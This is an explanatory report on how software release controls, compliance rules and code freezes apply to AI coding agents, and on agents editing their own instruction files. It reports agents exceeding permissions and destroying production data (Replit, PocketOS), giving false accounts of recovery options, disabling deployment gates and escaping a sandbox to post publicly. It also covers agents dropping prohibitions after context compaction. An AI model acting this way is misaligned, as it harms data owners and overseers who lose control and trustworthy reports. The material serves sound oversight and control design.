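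A company's own change management policy may be stricter than CC8.1. *SOC2 Framework Details*, from the compliance software company Openlane, advises companies to write such a policy and then follow it. If the policy says a colleague reviews every change, accepting Copilot's approval in place of a colleague's breaks the policy, even if CC8.1 would have allowed a policy that let Copilot approve changes. The company should therefore rewrite the policy and discuss it with the auditor before it lets a model's approval count.

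### The payment card standard

Companies that handle card payments must meet the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Version 4.0.1 is more explicit than SOC 2 about who must review a change, but only when bespoke and custom software is reviewed manually. WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software* reproduces the requirement. Reviewers must be "individuals other than the originating code author" and know about secure coding, and management must review and approve the change before release.

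"Individuals" and "management" clearly refer to people. The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.2.3.1* explains that someone formally responsible for releases can count as management, as long as they are neither the author nor the reviewer. When Ruth writes the code herself, the requirement therefore involves three people: Ruth, Omar as reviewer and a manager. If an agent is the "originating code author", Ruth could be the reviewer, and two people would be enough. An assessor could reasonably object that Ruth counts as the author because she directed the agent, but the quoted wording doesn't specify whether she does.

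The rule about individuals applies only "if manual code reviews are performed". The standard requires code review, but WithPCI shows that the review can be manual, automated or a combination, so a company that relied entirely on automated review would not have to meet the rule. Even under an older version of the standard, when automated tools mostly searched code for known patterns of weakness, SecurityMetrics' *Code Reviews* listed them among the acceptable reviewers other than the author. The permission for automated processes does not exclude a language model, though there is no evidence that its drafters had one in mind.

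A company that took this route would still have to prove that the review happened, because assessors examine evidence that changes went through every element of the required review. As Kosli found, a model's own report that it read everything may not be enough.

Requirement 6.5.4 separates roles and functions between production and the environments where developers build and test, so that only reviewed and approved changes reach production. Because it concerns roles, a company could assign some of them to software. But an agent that writes code in the test environment and also has Ruth's access to production combines roles that the requirement separates. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 to v4.0.1 Summary of Changes* lists no changes that adapt requirements to new threats or technology. The rules therefore still reflect version 4.0, from early 2022, when few companies had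 coding agents.

### Controls over financial reporting

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of US-listed companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting. The Act doesn't specify who must approve a software change. Companies usually apply COSO's general framework and must then convince their auditors that the controls work. If the shop were listed and its order service supplied the sales figures, changes to that service could matter to the audit.

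COSO's 2026 guidance recommends "independent validation steps (human or automated)" for AI-related changes. In context, this means changes to AI systems, such as a new model or prompt, not every change an AI writes. The guidance leaves ordinary change management and separation of duties to existing rules, which it calls necessary. A company therefore can't cite the recommendation as general permission to let a model approve code.

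COSO's definition of reliance is more useful here. Management relies on AI when it uses an AI system's output as part of the evidence that a control over financial reporting works. In COSO's example, AI matches journal entries to documents, and management approves the posting based only on the AI's output. This counts as reliance even though a person gave the approval. It would not count if the person repeated the matching for all the entries or a sample and documented the result.

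The same test could apply to code review. If Omar approves a change to the sales figures only because Copilot found no problems, the company is relying on Copilot, even though Omar's name is on the approval. COSO would then expect the company to document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it samples the results, and keep evidence that the control worked. The company may have difficulty documenting the model version, because GitHub selects the model for Copilot's reviews.

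### Article 17 in the European Union

Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the European Union must follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which shares the abbreviation DORA with the survey programme. The European Commission's *Article 17 ICT change management* (2024), part of Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, sets out detailed rules on changes. They cover all changes to software, hardware, systems and security parameters, including those made without a commit.

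Firms must ensure "the independence of the functions that approve changes" from the functions that request and implement them. A function is a part of the organisation or a role within it, so this wording doesn't require the approver to be a person. But it is stricter than many review rules because it bars the requester, as well as the implementer, from approving the change. If Ruth asks for a change and her agent makes it, a function independent of both must approve it, whichever account the agent used.

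A second agent under Ruth's control would fail this test, but one that another department controls might pass. Standard changes could also pass if an independent function defines them in advance and keeps control of the definition. These are interpretations of the wording, and a supervisor could demand more.

### What auditors customarily accept

Auditors have relied on people more than the rules require. ISACA notes that they have traditionally used reviews, approvals and separation of duties as proof that a release meets management's expectations. The audit firm Sensiba's *Independent Code Review (systematically enforced segregation of duties)* describes the aim as having at least two individuals involved in every code change. It accepts several methods, including enforced peer review, enforced approval before deployment, and access rules that stop developers from releasing code.

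An auditor who follows this practice would probably accept Omar's approval of an agent's change, especially if the hosting service required that approval. Ruth's case would be harder to accept because she and her agent made the change with no other person involved. Openlane adds that a company should be able to show who authorised, tested and implemented each change, and that developers' access to production is one of the most common deficiencies.

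Some companies define approval by what the approver does. *Deployment Approvals*, the software company Stacc's description of its own control, requires someone who understands what is changing and accepts the risk. A model might describe the change correctly, but it can't accept the risk on the company's behalf in any sense that would matter after a failure. For a standard change, the person who authorised the category has accepted the risk in advance.

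Recent guidance from audit firms and standards bodies leaves much of this to judgement. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* advises companies to match the level of human review, approval and separation of duties to the risk of each use. EY reads COSO's guidance as requiring evidence of how AI shapes judgements, as well as checks on the final output. On either view, a model's approval of a spelling correction would need less support than its approval of a change to payments.

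In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025), the PCI Security Standards Council, which publishes the card standard, rules that AI cannot be the assessor who judges whether a company complies. It may help with document review and data analysis. The rule doesn't forbid a company from using a model to approve changes, but a human assessor will have to find that arrangement convincing. Software makers already give their own advice on agents in payment systems. jPOS, for example, recommends explicit confirmation from a person before an agent modifies production data.

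A company can prepare for agent-made changes by making every change traceable. *Unauthorised change*, published by FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, defines a change as unauthorised if it lacks a verifiable, auditable chain of custody, regardless of who or what made it. By that definition, an agent that raises a timeout and leaves no record of a request or approval has made an unauthorised change, even if its permissions allowed the command.

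## Does a code freeze hold when it is only an instruction?

A release control can be just an announcement. Before the shop's biggest sale of the year, its head of engineering might write to all staff that nobody may change production between Thursday evening and Tuesday morning without permission. Almost nobody deploys anything during the freeze, even though the branches stay unlocked and everyone's passwords still work.

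The message works because of the people who read it. Ruth still remembers it on Saturday, after reading a hundred other messages. She knows she would have to explain any outage she caused during the freeze, and would struggle to justify it. If she isn't sure whether a database setting counts as a change, she asks Omar or waits until Tuesday.

An agent can receive the same freeze announcement in the conversation or in an instruction file such as AGENTS.md, which it reads when it starts work. But it works only from the text in its context, it has no job to lose, and whether it stops to ask depends on its model and settings. Because an announced freeze is only an instruction, nothing else stops a command that breaks the freeze if the agent doesn't follow it.

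### The Replit deletion of July 2025

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with the AI agent on Replit, a browser-based development platform. He described the experiment in a series of social media posts. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, he had declared a "code and action freeze", and his instructions to the agent included "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission".

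The freeze was only a written instruction. The agent worked in the development environment, but it could also reach the production database, and Replit had no mode to stop it from making changes. On the ninth day, Lemkin found that the agent had deleted the live data, which covered 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. When he asked about it, the agent confirmed that it had run database commands without permission during the freeze.

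Lemkin then asked about getting the data back, and the agent wrongly told him that a rollback would not work. The Stack, which was sceptical of the whole affair, pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. Lemkin did recover the data, manually according to Fortune and through the platform's rollback according to *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026). Both accounts could be right if Lemkin started the rollback himself. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim about the rollback.

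Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development and production databases, promised better rollbacks, and started work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without risking their code. The separation is the most relevant change because it would have protected Lemkin's data even if the agent had ignored every instruction.

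When asked why it had deleted the data, the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". Many headlines repeated "panicked", but the agent's statement is not evidence of what caused the deletion. A model trained on many human apologies can write a fluent one whether or not its explanation fits what happened. This agent had also just made a false statement about rollback, so its account of its own behaviour deserves no more trust than that statement. *Rethinking Autonomy* (2025) also warns that such human-like statements can mislead.

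Better evidence would include the prompts, the log of the agent's actions, the database operations and any human approvals. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which assesses the case as an insurer might, lists these among the records a claim would need. Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders can't tell whether the freeze notice was missing from the agent's context when it ran the command, or was there and the agent deleted the data anyway.

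### How an instruction can fail

Suppose that the shop has put its freeze notice into the conversation with Ruth's agent. The notice can fail in several ways without any attacker:

- It can drop out of the agent's context during a long session.
- It can conflict with the task. If Ruth tells the agent to stop the errors in the order service, it may be unable to finish without deploying something.
- The agent can read it as not covering the action. A "code freeze" doesn't obviously include a database command, or a new timeout on the live service.
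- Other text can override it, such as a repair guide that tells the reader to deploy a fix immediately.

Researchers have measured some of these failures, but mostly in experiments where the prohibition names the forbidden action precisely. The results show less about loosely worded prohibitions such as "code freeze".

### Prohibitions that drop out of the context

When a session grows too long for a model's context window, the program that runs the agent usually has a model summarise the work so far, then continues from the summary. This is called compaction. If the summary omits the freeze, the agent carries on as if nobody had announced one.

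*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on tasks in which a company rule prohibited a later request. No agent broke the rule while it was in context. After the context was compacted into a summary once, agents broke the rule in 30 percent of runs, though the rate was 59 percent for two of the models and zero for another. All of these violations occurred when the summary had left out the rule, and agents broke it in 38 percent of those runs.

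Violations rose most for rules specific to one company, by 50 percentage points after compaction, compared with 6 points for general safety norms such as not leaking secrets, which models often follow without being told. A freeze is a company-specific rule, because deploying on a Friday is normally allowed and only the instruction gives a model reason to avoid it.

Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was an ordinary instruction from the user, but did not increase when Chen put it in the system message, a block of standing text that compaction left intact. Reinserting the rule after every compaction brought violations back to zero and added about 47 tokens (pieces of words). The experiment used deliberately short summaries, so 30 percent is not an estimate for ordinary sessions. In a separate test, violations fell from 28 to 7 percent as the limit on the summary rose from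 15 words to 300.

Real sessions show the same loss, though not its consequences. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) extracted 269 user instructions from 44 coding sessions and checked which survived the next summary. Summaries lost 6.2 percent of the instructions about what to build, but 36.8 percent of those about what not to do or touch. An agent can often work out what it is building by rereading its own files, but those files don't record a prohibition that exists only in the conversation.

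Summaries often omit prohibitions even when the prompt asks the model to preserve them. In another test by Salle and colleagues, the summary prompt asked for constraints, but on average about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. Results varied widely by model, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting an average of 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.7. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, when prompted to keep safety rules, retained 53 percent of them after one round of compaction and 10 percent after five.

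Compaction, which replaces an agent's conversation with a summary, is safe if the summary keeps the agent's limits. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), five models stayed within their limits in every run, whether they had the full conversation or a summary that included the limits. They exceeded the limits substantially more often when the summary left them out.

A rule can also lose its effect while it is still in the context. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave models eight rules at the start of a simulated debugging session. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73 percent of runs at the fifth turn but only 33 percent at the sixteenth. It included a required incident number in all its answers at every turn tested. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, followed both prohibitions and requirements almost perfectly.

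Gamage used formatting rules because a program can check them reliably, and nobody knows whether compliance with a deployment ban would decline at the same rate. But the result is a reason not to rely on reminders the agent writes itself. An agent could begin every report with "code freeze in effect", as instructed, and still deploy.

### Prohibitions that stand in the way of the task

During a freeze, an agent whose task requires deployment can comply only by stopping and reporting back. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) set up a similar situation in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*. They told agents to deploy version 4.2.0 to production, although the deployment required an approval token that the release manager had not issued. The agents could always leave the task unfinished and explain why.

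Three models with openly available weights still deployed, or otherwise broke the rules, in 67 percent of 48 runs. The rate rose to 98 percent when the researchers added a line telling the agent not to stop until the work was done, and repeated a similar message whenever it tried to stop early. Developers often add such prompts because they improve results on long tasks.

With the extra pressure still in place, the violation rate was 96 percent when a scripted user told the agent "I trust you. Keep going" and 71 percent when the user kept asking the agent to justify its last action. Questioning therefore offset most of the effect of the added pressure, but did little to prevent the violations that occurred even without that pressure.

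The commercial model in the experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna, never broke the deployment rule in 16 runs under any condition. But under pressure to finish, it broke the rules in 11 of 16 runs of another task involving records under a legal hold. A company therefore can't assume that an agent that has followed one prohibition will follow another.

Some agents in the deployment task got past the gate by editing it. A configuration file stated that only the release manager was allowed to change the setting `enforce`, but agents changed it from true to false. One agent rewrote the check inside the deployment script. Because the agents had write access to the gate, it was in practice another instruction rather than a technical barrier.

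In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested coding agents on small repositories, with and without a file of rules, and placed a filter outside the agents' reach in front of a simulated service. In 90 steps behind the filter, the agents attempted only five forbidden requests, three without the rules file and two with it, and the filter blocked them all. Five attempts are too few to show whether the rules file had any effect, and an error in Dhuri's script prevented a test of the file without the filter.

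The same study shows that agents can resolve conflicting instructions differently. One rule required them to add protection against processing a request twice, while another required them to do exactly what the task asked. Three agents followed the task, but Codex added the protection, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0 to 67.7 percent. If Ruth and Omar use different agents, those agents may interpret the same freeze notice differently.

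### Other text that overrides the prohibition

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the company's test of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but under the contest's own instructions, participants open a pull request on GitHub.

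The model followed the contest's instructions, which meant getting past its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to block outside access. It spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one, and opened a pull request in the public repository. OpenAI quickly closed the request, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later record submissions cited it. Earlier models had given up on the pull request when they met the same barrier.

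Both the instruction and the sandbox failed here, which shows that a sandbox's limits hold only as well as the system enforcing them. OpenAI paused access to the model, then restored it with a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can suspend a session. It also reported that its models had been worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training for this had helped. These are the company's own findings, and it did not publish how often such failures occurred.

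An instruction can also outlast its purpose. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) examined what two agents do when AGENTS.md contradicts the existing code. The agents' choices matched the code about 4 percent of the time, and 91 percent after the researchers added one sentence to correct this. The experiment tested how agents write code, not when they release it. Still, it suggests that a freeze notice left in AGENTS.md after the freeze ends could keep an agent from deploying for weeks, unless the notice includes an end date and the agent checks it.

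### Enforcing the freeze outside the agent

A company can enforce a freeze with systems the agent can't change. Each of the usual mechanisms blocks only some routes to production.

| Mechanism | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Locked branch | New commits on the branch | Deployment of code merged earlier, or commands sent directly to the live service |
| Deployment rule | Deployments by accounts without the right, or without a required approval | Commands that bypass the deployment system |
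| Change calendar, a list of closed periods that software checks before it acts | Any job that checks the calendar | Any job or command that doesn't |
| Revoked credentials | Everything the agent would do with them | Actions with another credential that the agent finds |

A locked branch would not have saved Lemkin's data, because it does not block direct commands. To block those too, the shop would have to revoke the agent's production credentials for the weekend, including any it inherits from Ruth.

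A freeze enforced by restricting credentials would also have to cover forgotten ones. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* describes an April 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, in which a coding agent hit a credential error while working in a test environment. It found a token with excessive permissions in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database and its backups. The hosting provider restored the data from its own copies, then changed its system to delay deletions. A delay is useful alongside a freeze because it gives people time to notice a command that got through.

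GitLab's guide *Deployment safety* describes several ways to keep these controls out of developers' reach. A team can restrict who may deploy to production and pass production secrets only to jobs on protected branches. It can also move the file that defines the deployment process to a separate repository with its own permissions, so that an agent that can edit the order service can't also edit the rules for releasing it.

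### GitLab's deploy freeze as a halfway case

A GitLab deploy freeze stops only the jobs that are set up to check for it, although the same guide says that during a freeze "no deployment can be executed". According to *Set a deploy freeze from the API*, GitLab's proposal for the feature, GitLab sets a variable called `CI_DEPLOY_FREEZE` when a job falls within a frozen period. A deployment job needs a rule that checks this variable, and without one it runs as usual.

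GitLab therefore signals the freeze to each pipeline, the sequence of automated jobs that builds and releases the code, and the pipeline has to include a rule that enforces it. This is more reliable than telling an agent about the freeze, because a correctly written rule gives the same result every time and can't be left out of a summary. But somebody has to write the rule for every service. For companies with many projects, GitLab (2024) suggests a shared template that each deployment job includes. If a person in a hurry or an agent adds a job without the template, that job would still run during the freeze.

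A freeze can also miss deployments that were already waiting when it began. GitLab's *Move CI_DEPLOY_FREEZE variable calculation to pipeline* records a change that made GitLab set the variable when it creates the pipeline. A user reported in GitLab's *Dynamically apply deploy freezes to existing pipelines* that, as a result, an engineer can still start a deployment by hand during the freeze if the change was merged before it began. An agent with the right to start jobs could presumably do the same. To prevent this, the shop would have to cancel all waiting deployments on Thursday evening or require a fresh approval for each.

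Anyone who can edit the pipeline file can also delete the freeze rule. If that includes the agent, the freeze is again only an instruction, like the `enforce` setting in the experiment by Lee and colleagues. Moving the file to a separate repository prevents this, and restricting production deployments to a few accounts covers jobs that lack the rule.

### The same freeze written twice

As an instruction, the shop's freeze might be two lines in AGENTS.md:

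```
CODE FREEZE until Tuesday 1 December 2026, 09:00.
Do not change production without permission from Omar.
```

As a permission, it would be a set of rules in the systems that control the branch, the deployments and the credentials. Written in plain terms instead of any product's syntax, they might be:

```
From Thursday 26 November, 18:00, to Tuesday 1 December, 09:00:

  main branch           read-only
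  production deploys    denied, unless Omar approves this revision
  agent credentials     no write access to production
  these rules           only the release team can edit them
```

At ten past three on Saturday morning, the database slows down and Ruth's routine starts an agent. If the freeze is only an instruction, the agent must have the two lines in its context, conclude that raising a timeout counts as changing production, and give them priority over its task of stopping the errors. It must also recognise that an error message saying "approved by Omar" isn't permission from Omar. If it does all of this, it writes a report and waits.

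If a permission enforces the freeze, the live timeout stays at five seconds even if the agent completely misunderstands the freeze, because the cloud platform rejects any command the agent's credential no longer allows. Customers still see errors, so somebody has to wake Omar.

It makes sense to tell the agent about the freeze and also enforce it. An agent that knows about the freeze can prepare a fix for Omar to approve, whereas one that meets an unexplained refusal may spend an hour looking for a way around it. The instruction saves time, but the shop relies on enforcement to protect production.

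### What a hard freeze costs

Code freezes are one of the oldest ways to protect software quality, but there is little research on them. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) describes how freezes work at Meta and notes that they significantly slow development.

Emergencies are the most obvious difficulty with enforcing a freeze. If a fault stops customers from paying on Saturday, the shop needs a fix that day. People can agree to make an exception to an announced freeze, but an enforced one needs an exception procedure that somebody has set up and tested beforehand. GitLab's *Allow overrides for Deploy Freezes*, a feature request, proposed that anyone who can set a freeze should also be able to override it. That is a reason to give agents neither right. An agent can request an exception and supply the evidence,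 and the person on call can approve one specific revision. If that procedure takes hours, engineers will be tempted to leave a powerful account open for emergencies, and an agent may find it.

Sometimes the freeze is itself the emergency measure. GitLab's *Production Change Lock* describes two mechanisms the company uses internally. One halts changes by whole departments during major holidays and company events. The other stops deployments of a single service, for instance to keep automation from overwriting a manual rollback. The shop could use the second kind after Omar sets the timeout back to five, to stop the night-time agent from raising it again.

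The backlog is a larger problem with agents than with people. Ruth and her colleagues write less code over a holiday weekend, but scheduled agents keep working. If the agents finish 50 changes a day from Friday to Monday, 200 are waiting on Tuesday morning, and the teams have tested most of them only against Thursday's code. Releasing them together creates a large batch, which DORA's surveys associate with failures. The shop could release them in small groups over several days. It could also pause the scheduled agents during the freeze, which loses little if nobody could have used the work before Tuesday.

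### Letting low-risk changes through

Meta reduced the drawbacks of code freezes by restricting only the changes most likely to cause an outage. At first, experts named the most important files in their areas. During a freeze, the system blocked changes to files in a "red zone". For files in a "yellow zone", developers had to give a reason and sometimes get an expert's approval.

Mockus and colleagues applied the experts' choices to past changes and found that those choices would have held back 27.3 percent of the changes and caught 38 percent of those that caused outages. That is moderately better than the roughly 27 percent that a random selection of the same size would have caught. A statistical model that scored each change caught 60.8 percent while holding back the same number. Its most important inputs were earlier outages, the number of reviewers and the number of files changed.

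Meta then used the model during a winter holiday freeze. The model held back 16 percent of changes. Developers merged 42 percent more changes than in the previous year's holiday period, and outages fell by 52 percent, though other differences between the two years may explain part of the improvement. Meta (2025) later reported that during a partner event in 2024, a version built on its Llama language model allowed more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would once have blocked, with minimal effect on production.

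The approach would suit agents that produce many small changes, but a company can't assume that the scores apply to those changes. The number of reviewers is a weaker signal if some reviewers are models. A written reason, like a risk assessment for a change board, is also weaker evidence when an agent writes it. Even with human authors, a third of the changes held back during an earlier freeze at Meta went through after the developer gave a reason. The scoring model would still have missed about 39 percent of the changes that caused outages, and Ruth's timeout, one line in one file, could easily be one of them.

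A risk score also applies only to changes that pass through the system that calculates it. In 2025 Meta was still extending its scores from code changes to configuration changes. The agent that deleted Lemkin's data submitted no code change, so there would have been nothing to score.

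## Who reviews an agent that edits its own instructions and skills?

An agent that ignores a freeze notice breaks the rule once, but an agent that edits the file containing the notice changes the rule for every later session. Many agents can make this edit because instruction files are ordinary text files, usually kept in the same repository as the code.

The edit often follows a correction. If Ruth tells her agent that the shop installs packages with pnpm instead of npm, the agent may add this to AGENTS.md so that she doesn't have to repeat it. The agent may also store it in its memory, a set of notes that persists between sessions and may be kept outside the repository.

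An agent that has worked out how to restore a test database can save the steps as a skill. According to *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a skill's name and description are always in the agent's context, and the full text enters only when the agent activates the skill. A skill can include scripts, so an agent that writes a skill may also be adding code for itself to run later.

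An agent with enough access can also change its own settings, such as the list of commands it may run without asking, or build itself new tools. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which alters its own tools while working on a software problem.

### How a self-edit differs from a code change

When Ruth's agent changes the timeout, it changes the order service's behavior but not its own. When it edits AGENTS.md, it changes how it will work later, and how any other agent that reads the file will work. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) reports that Claude Code has read the file since September 2026. An agent from one company can therefore write instructions for an agent from another.

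A self-edit can also take effect much sooner. Somebody has to merge and deploy a new timeout before it affects customers, but an edited instruction file on Ruth's laptop applies the next time an agent loads it, even if nobody has committed the edit. If the agent writes to a memory outside the repository, there is no pull request.

Even with a pull request, the diff shows Omar only the new sentence. He has to guess how it will affect what agents do, which can depend on the rest of the file. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, points out that two instructions may cover the same requirement, so deleting either one does no harm but deleting both does. To be sure which instructions a file needs, somebody would have to test every subset. The median file in Chakrabarti's sample has 39 instructions, and therefore about 550 billion subsets.

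### One sentence and the next ten tasks

Suppose Ruth asks her agent to reword the email that confirms an order. The shop's integration tests, which run the order service with a real database, take 25 minutes. That morning they fail because the test database is down. The failure is unrelated to the email, so the agent finishes the task without running them and adds a line to AGENTS.md: "Skip the slow integration tests." Skipping them was sensible that morning, but the line omits the outage and has no end date.

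The next four tasks are small changes to text and documentation. The agent skips the tests, saves 25 minutes each time, and breaks nothing. In the fifth task it renames a column in the orders table and overlooks a query that still uses the old name. The quick tests pass because they use a simulated database.

In the sixth task, the agent runs the slow tests despite the instruction. They fail because of the renamed column, but the agent takes the line in AGENTS.md as a sign that these tests are unreliable and carries on. In the seventh and eighth, it adds features and writes only quick tests for them. In the ninth, it saves a skill for preparing releases that leaves out the integration tests, so deleting the line from AGENTS.md would no longer fix the problem. In the tenth, Ruth asks it to tidy the file that defines the automated checks, and it removes the integration tests there too, to match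 the instructions.

The agent could realistically follow the line most of the time but not always. Wang and colleagues compared old and new versions of real skills on requests where a newly added rule mattered. Across 16 open-weight models giving a single answer, the new version raised compliance with the rule by an average of 41 percentage points. The effect was smaller for agents that did the work in a sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the required action in 62 percent of runs with the old skill and 81 percent with the new one. These rules named a specific command, path or identifier, so a vague line about "slow" tests might have less effect.

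Mistakes can also accumulate without anyone noticing the cause. If one change in twenty contains a fault that only the slow tests would catch, ten changes have about a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of including at least one such fault. The table shows where each release control could have helped.

| Control | When the agent adds the line | During the next ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Records when the line arrived and under whose account | Doesn't show that the agent skipped any tests |
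| Review by Omar | Catches the line if he reads the prose as carefully as the code | May catch the overlooked query in task five or the missing checks in task ten |
| Separation of duties | Doesn't apply, because the agent needs no right to deploy | Stops the agent from releasing the fault itself, but not from proposing it |
| Change advisory board | Catches the line only if the board treats instruction files as changes | May ask for test results before the column changes |
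| Code freeze | A locked branch keeps the line out of the shared branch, but not out of the agent's memory | Delays the fault |
| Tests run by the release system | Pass, because no test covers the sentence | Catch the fault in task five, unless somebody has removed them |

Omar had the easiest opportunity to catch the line, when it was one sentence in a pull request about an email. The release system was the most reliable control, provided it ran the integration tests regardless of what the agent had done. It would have blocked the renamed column five tasks before the agent removed the tests. If the agent had saved the line in its memory instead, most entries in the table's middle column would be empty.

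A board has good grounds for treating an edit to an instruction file as a change. ITIL's definition of a change is broad enough to cover it. COSO's advice on changes to prompts covers it too, because AGENTS.md becomes part of the prompt once an agent loads it.

An investigator who suspects an agent's instructions can at least recover earlier versions if they are in the repository. Voria, Cannavale and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?*, plan to do this on a large scale by retrieving the instruction file as it existed at each commit and comparing the quality of agents' code after different kinds of edit. They have not published results yet. The method can't recover an agent's memory if it wasn't stored with the code.

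### Who edits the files that guide agents?

Agents already take part in many of these edits in public repositories. In October 2026, Zarzycki examined all 22,854 repositories that GitHub's search returned in thirteen languages with at least 1,000 stars and recent activity. Of these, 26.3 percent had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in their main directory. Agents left a signature or co-author line on 24.5 percent of the 106,279 commits that touched these files. In 36.4 percent of repositories with their own file history, at least one commit with such a mark edited the instructions after their creation.

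These figures could be too high or too low. A signature doesn't show which text the agent wrote, and Ruth may have dictated the line word for word. Many agents leave no signature, and some projects forbid agents to credit themselves in commit messages. Of the adopting repositories with any signed commit among their latest 100, 88 percent had one from Claude, but this reflects how often Claude signs its commits more than its share of the work.

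Skills show a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues reconstructed the histories of 3,159 skills with at least one revision. An agent or bot signed 37.6 percent of the revisions, compared with 40.5 percent of other commits in the same repositories. Agents therefore seem to edit skills about as freely as they edit other files. Many of the revisions were substantive, since 55 percent of the skills gained or lost a rule or a procedural step between their first and last versions.

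It is unclear whether anyone but the author reviews an agent's instruction files. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) examines the edit histories of 448 files from 283 repositories. The median file had one author, and 40.4 percent had only one recorded edit. The sample comes from a dataset of agents' pull requests, so the one author may be an agent's account or a developer who runs an agent. A file with one author can still have a reviewer, but few files list who is responsible for them. Across four file formats, an average of 18.8 percent contained any information about owners or contacts.

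The same study suggests that edits after a failure, like the one in the example, are common for some tools. For GitHub Copilot's instruction files, 48.2 percent of updates came within 14 days of an agent's pull request that had failed or needed heavy review. The timing doesn't prove that the failure caused the update. Learning from failures is one of the main reasons to have such files, but an edit made right after a failure may be too specific to help with much else.

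Instructions tend to stay in the file once they are added. Chakrabarti followed 247,694 instructions in 1,867 repositories and found that the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its life. Wholesale rewrites removed about two thirds of the instructions that disappeared. In a model fitted to the other deletions, the chance that somebody removes an instruction halves with roughly every three further commits to the file, and about three quarters of instructions would never be removed individually. If Ruth doesn't notice the line about slow tests within the first few edits, she probably won't delete it later.

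Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why an instruction is there and don't dare to remove it. Only 0.9 percent of the instructions contained a reason. Without one, nobody at the shop would know a year later that "slow" had meant "the database was down on Tuesday". The histories are observational, so other explanations may also contribute.

### Do agents write good instructions for themselves?

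If agents reliably improved their own instructions, a company could accept some bad lines for the sake of the good ones. The best-known test of whether they do is *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which has 87 tasks from fields such as software, finance and natural science. Automated tests check whether each result is right. People wrote or collected the benchmark's "curated" skills, and reviewers rejected any that gave away the answer to a task.

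For three combinations of agent program and model, the researchers also let the agent write its own skills. In one session, the agent read the task and wrote skills without solving it. It then attempted the task in a fresh session with only those skills.

| Agent and model | No skills | Skills the agent wrote | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
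| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three agents did worse with their own skills than with none. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on skills, reports an average loss of only 1.3 points on an earlier version of the benchmark, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the models and the set-up.

Li and colleagues read a few session records to find out why. Ten of twelve records from Codex and Gemini showed no sign that the agent had opened the skills, so the skills' content can't explain the result in those runs. In one Claude run, the agent used up the session writing the skill and never delivered the solution, although it had already produced a correct file.

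Other skills did harm because the agent trusted them. For a task about a three-dimensional scan, the agent had written a skill warning that the coordinates were in millimetres, with a script to convert them. In both later runs, the agent used the script without question and reported a mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The task was ambiguous, and the researchers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well. But the agent had recorded its guess as a "critical gotcha", so the agent in a fresh session had no way of knowing that it was a guess.

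In the clearest success, a self-written skill led to a perfect score on a task that Claude had failed with the curated skill. But the agent had written the skill in the same environment that the tests would examine, and it listed the exact elements the tests would check. A company that judges self-edits only by test results could mistake this kind of note for an improvement.

SkillsBench doesn't quite match what happens at the shop. Its agents wrote their skills before they had solved anything, whereas Ruth's agent writes after a correction or a failure and so has some experience to draw on. Better methods can also change the result. *Skill∞* (2026) reports that agents scored 60.7 percent on SkillsBench with automatically optimised skills, 56.4 percent with human-curated skills, 45.5 percent with no skills and 42.9 percent with plain self-written skills. Agents can apparently produce good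 skills through optimisation, but that is weak support for trusting a line that an agent adds once and nobody tests.

### When the edit disables the check

The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) shows what can happen when an agent is allowed to edit its own program and not only its notes. The system keeps an archive of coding agents, produces modified versions of them, and continues from several promising ones in parallel. In one experiment, the researchers used it to reduce how often agents falsely claimed to have used a tool. A detector looked for these false claims using log markers that indicate tool use.

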